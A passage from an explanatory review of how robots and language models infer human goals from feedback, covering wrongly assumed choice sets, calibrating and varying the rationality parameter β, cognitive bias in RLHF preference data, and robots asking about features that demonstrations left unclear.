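| Class | Shopper notices | Robot assumes | Shopper buys | Belief in "thrifty", correct set | Belief in "thrifty", robot's set |
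|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $1, $2, $3 | $1, $2 | $1 | 88% | 73% |
| A2 | $1, $2 | $1, $2, $3 | $1 | 73% | 88% |
| A3 | $1, $2 | $1, $3 | $1 | 73% | 88% |
| B2 | $2, $3 | $1, $2, $3 | $2 | 73% | 50% |
| B3 | $2, $3 | $1, $2 | $2 | 73% | 27% |

In the A2 row, the robot assumes the shopper rejected a $3 pack they never saw, and the error happens to help. In the B3 row, the shopper bought what the robot considers the worst available pack for a thrifty person, so the robot wrongly concludes that the shopper isn't thrifty.

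Freedman and colleagues tested 24 random pairs of option sets for each class in simulated gridworlds with lava. They measured regret, which is the reward the robot would have earned if it had assumed the right set minus the reward it did earn, so negative regret means the error helped. Average regret was 0.04 for A1, −0.04 for A2, about zero for A3, 0.23 for B2 and 2.06 for B3. The median was zero in every class, and a single case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of the B3 average. Most of these errors did no harm, but a few B3 errors lost the robot a lot of reward.

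Freedman and colleagues prove that A1 and A2 errors cancel out, giving zero expected regret, if the person would make the same choice from either set and the robot is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the second for the first. Whatever the robot loses by assuming the first set when the second is correct, it gains by assuming the second when the first is correct. Either error can still be harmful on its own, and a designer whose sets are always too small gets the losses without the offsetting gains.

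They suggest erring towards a large set of options, because this makes A2 errors more likely and B3 errors less likely. The case for avoiding B3 errors is good, but the evidence that A2 errors help is weak, since an average of −0.04 over 24 cases with a standard deviation of 0.49 could easily be chance. The original peanut example also counts against this advice, because the robot's set there is too large, which is a B2 error. If the shopper notices only the $2 pack and the robot assumes they also saw the $1 pack, its belief in "thrifty" falls to 27%, as it did with the B3 error. After five such purchases, the robot would be 99% sure that the shopper likes flashy packaging. Estimating β would not expose the error, because someone who always buys the same pack looks highly rational.

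Freedman and colleagues simulated one such bias. Their simulated person considered only routes that ended at a square labelled "goal", and so had to cross lava. The robot assumed that the person had rejected a route that avoided the lava, and its regret was 0.67. The researchers propose that a robot could check its assumed options with the person.

### Fitting β on known tasks

A consistent mistake is easier to notice if the robot knows what the person was trying to do. Ghosal and colleagues estimated β in a separate calibration phase, in which people gave feedback for rewards the robot already knew. Some kinds of feedback are harder to give well than others, so the researchers fitted a different β for each of three kinds: demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, and emergency stops, where the person picks when the robot should halt.

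In the simulations, the robot had to infer the values of four tile colours on a grid. It calibrated β on four known rewards, with five pieces of feedback for each, and then received five more for an unknown reward. When the simulated people were noisier than the default of β = 1, the fitted value led to much lower regret than the default and about the same regret as the true β.

Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it, because a robot that assumes too much rationality becomes confident in the wrong goal whenever the person makes a mistake. In the choice between the café and the park, suppose the two goals are equally likely, differ by one point, and the robot sees one turn. If the person's β is 1 but the robot assumes 5, its average log loss is 1.35, compared with 0.58 for the correct value. If the person's β is 5 but the robot assumes 1, its average log loss is 0.32, compared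 with 0.04. Overestimating β therefore adds 0.77 to the loss, while underestimating it adds only 0.28.

Ghosal and colleagues recommend a low β when no accurate estimate is available, but in their results, underestimating β made the inferred values of the colours less accurate, though it hardly affected the robot's later behaviour. It can also lead a robot to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. In one test, people were very noisy at demonstrations (β = 0.1) and very reliable at comparisons (β = 10), and a robot that assumed β = 1 for everything undervalued comparisons. Even when people are equally noisy at both, comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations if β is low, because a noisy demonstrator may choose any of a large number of uninformative paths, while a well-chosen comparison offers only two, both useful.

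They also simulated people with systematic biases on top of the noise. Fitting β reduced regret for short-sighted people and for people who cared mostly about the best moment of an experience. In a test that combined these two biases, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the person, on a scale where 0 is the best possible and 1 is no better than random behaviour.

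Fitting β did not help with optimists. The best value varied from one reward to another, so a β calibrated on known tasks was wrong for new ones. For extremely short-sighted people, the fitted β was stable and the Boltzmann model predicted their behaviour closely, but the robot still did worse than with an exact model because every candidate reward explained their behaviour about equally well.

For the user with the swapped controls, calibration does stop the robot from heading for the wrong goal. If this user presses "right" 90% of the time when asked to go left, the best-fitting β is zero, so the robot ignores their later presses. But a fitted β can show only that a person is unreliable, not in which direction they err. The method of Reddy and colleagues could recover the right goal from the same data.

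In a user study, seven people gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. For each reward, Ghosal and colleagues fitted β using data from the other four. This improved inference from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost optimally. The gain was especially large when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request. Like the method of Reddy and colleagues, calibration depends on getting people to pursue an assigned reward, and it can't reveal a bias that the calibration tasks don't trigger.

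### A different β for each answer

A person's reliability can vary from one answer to the next. In a well-known psychology experiment, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with discrimination. Most judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. A fixed β treats such errors as random, although most people make the same one. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* instead sets β separately for each comparison in the data used to train a language model. Another language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the chosen response reflects a cognitive bias. Then

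β = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(τ − D)))

where τ is a threshold and c sets how sharply β falls around it. The main experiment used τ = 0.4 and c = 30, so β is 0.95 when D is 0.3 but only 0.05 when D is 0.5.

The researchers turned about 29,000 test questions, covering 29 biases, into pairs of one biased and one unbiased answer. Simulated annotators, rather than people, chose between the answers and preferred the biased one three times out of four. Mistral-7B gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before training on these preferences, 1.8% after training with β = 1, and 67.6% after training with a separate β for each comparison. Other fixed values of β did no better than 1, and neither did random ones. Training with a separate β for each comparison also improved Qwen3-8B, from 45.8% to 60.0%.

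No fixed β could work because, for a given question, one comparison favours the unbiased answer and three favour the biased one, each with a pull proportional to its β. The unbiased answer gets the higher reward only if its β is more than three times that of the biased answer. For the same reason, lowering β for every comparison on a question that invites bias isn't enough. On a smaller data set, this gave an accuracy of 9.4%, compared with 54.6% when β depended on the response.

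Much of the information about the right answer came from the judge rather than the annotators. In one version of the experiment, the annotators chose the biased answer exactly half the time, so their choices carried no information about which answer was right. The method was still 82.7% accurate, compared with 47.9% for β = 1. Its performance also depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, the method beat the fixed β by over 80 percentage points. For four biases that the judge identified less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point.

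The judge may also mistake a genuine but unusual preference for a bias. The researchers acknowledge this risk of paternalism, but their tests could not measure it because they had defined an unbiased answer to every question.

A bias that the judge misses and the annotators share would pass into the reward. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could cause such a bias. They have no data yet, only a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but their statistical argument is sound. Differences between annotators average out only if they point in different directions. Suppose two responses are equally good, but strained annotators make half of the judgements and see the more soothing response as 1 point better. At β = 1, the soothing response wins 62% of the time, and the robot infers that it is 0.47 points better.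 More comparisons make the robot more confident in this figure. If the robot assumes a lower β for all annotators, the figure rises, reaching 0.94 points at β = 0.5.

### Asking about what the demonstrations left unclear

People demonstrating a task can attend to only some of the things they care about. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may steer carefully around a laptop but forget to keep the mug away from people. *Robots That Know What to Ask* uses variation between demonstrations to find such gaps. The person was probably controlling the features that hardly vary, but not those that vary widely. The robot then explains what it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations.

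That puts the burden back on someone who has already struggled to demonstrate the feature. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, have the robot show the person two paths and ask which is better. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about the unclear ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the pair of paths whose comparison should reduce its remaining uncertainty the most, and can tell the person which feature to focus on. The human model has a separate β for each feature l:

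P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ_l β_l w_l [φ_l(A) − φ_l(B)]))

Here w_l is the feature's weight in the reward and φ_l is its total along a path. If the robot has asked the person to focus on one feature, it sets β_l to zero for all the others.

In simulations with a robot arm, discarding the unclear estimates improved performance by an average of 13.0% after five questions, compared with standard active learning. In a study with 12 people, discarding these estimates and telling people what to focus on each significantly improved the inferred reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. Participants found the questions easier with an explanation. But the experimenters gave the robot the correct list of unclear features, so the study didn't test whether the robot could identify those features itself.

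When the robot's questions focus on one feature, the answers don't show how to trade that feature off against the others. In simulations with one unclear feature, the robot's performance peaked after a few such questions and then declined. When the robot wrongly classed a well-demonstrated feature as unclear, it discarded a good estimate and did worse until the answers had replaced it.

The opposite mistake would be harder to correct. Suppose a demonstrator always carries the mug too close to the laptop because the arm is awkward to move farther out. The distance hardly varies, so the robot would conclude that it had been demonstrated well, keep the wrong estimate and ask about another feature. If the robot also told the person to focus on that other feature, it would set β to zero for the distance from the laptop, and the person's answers could not correct the error.
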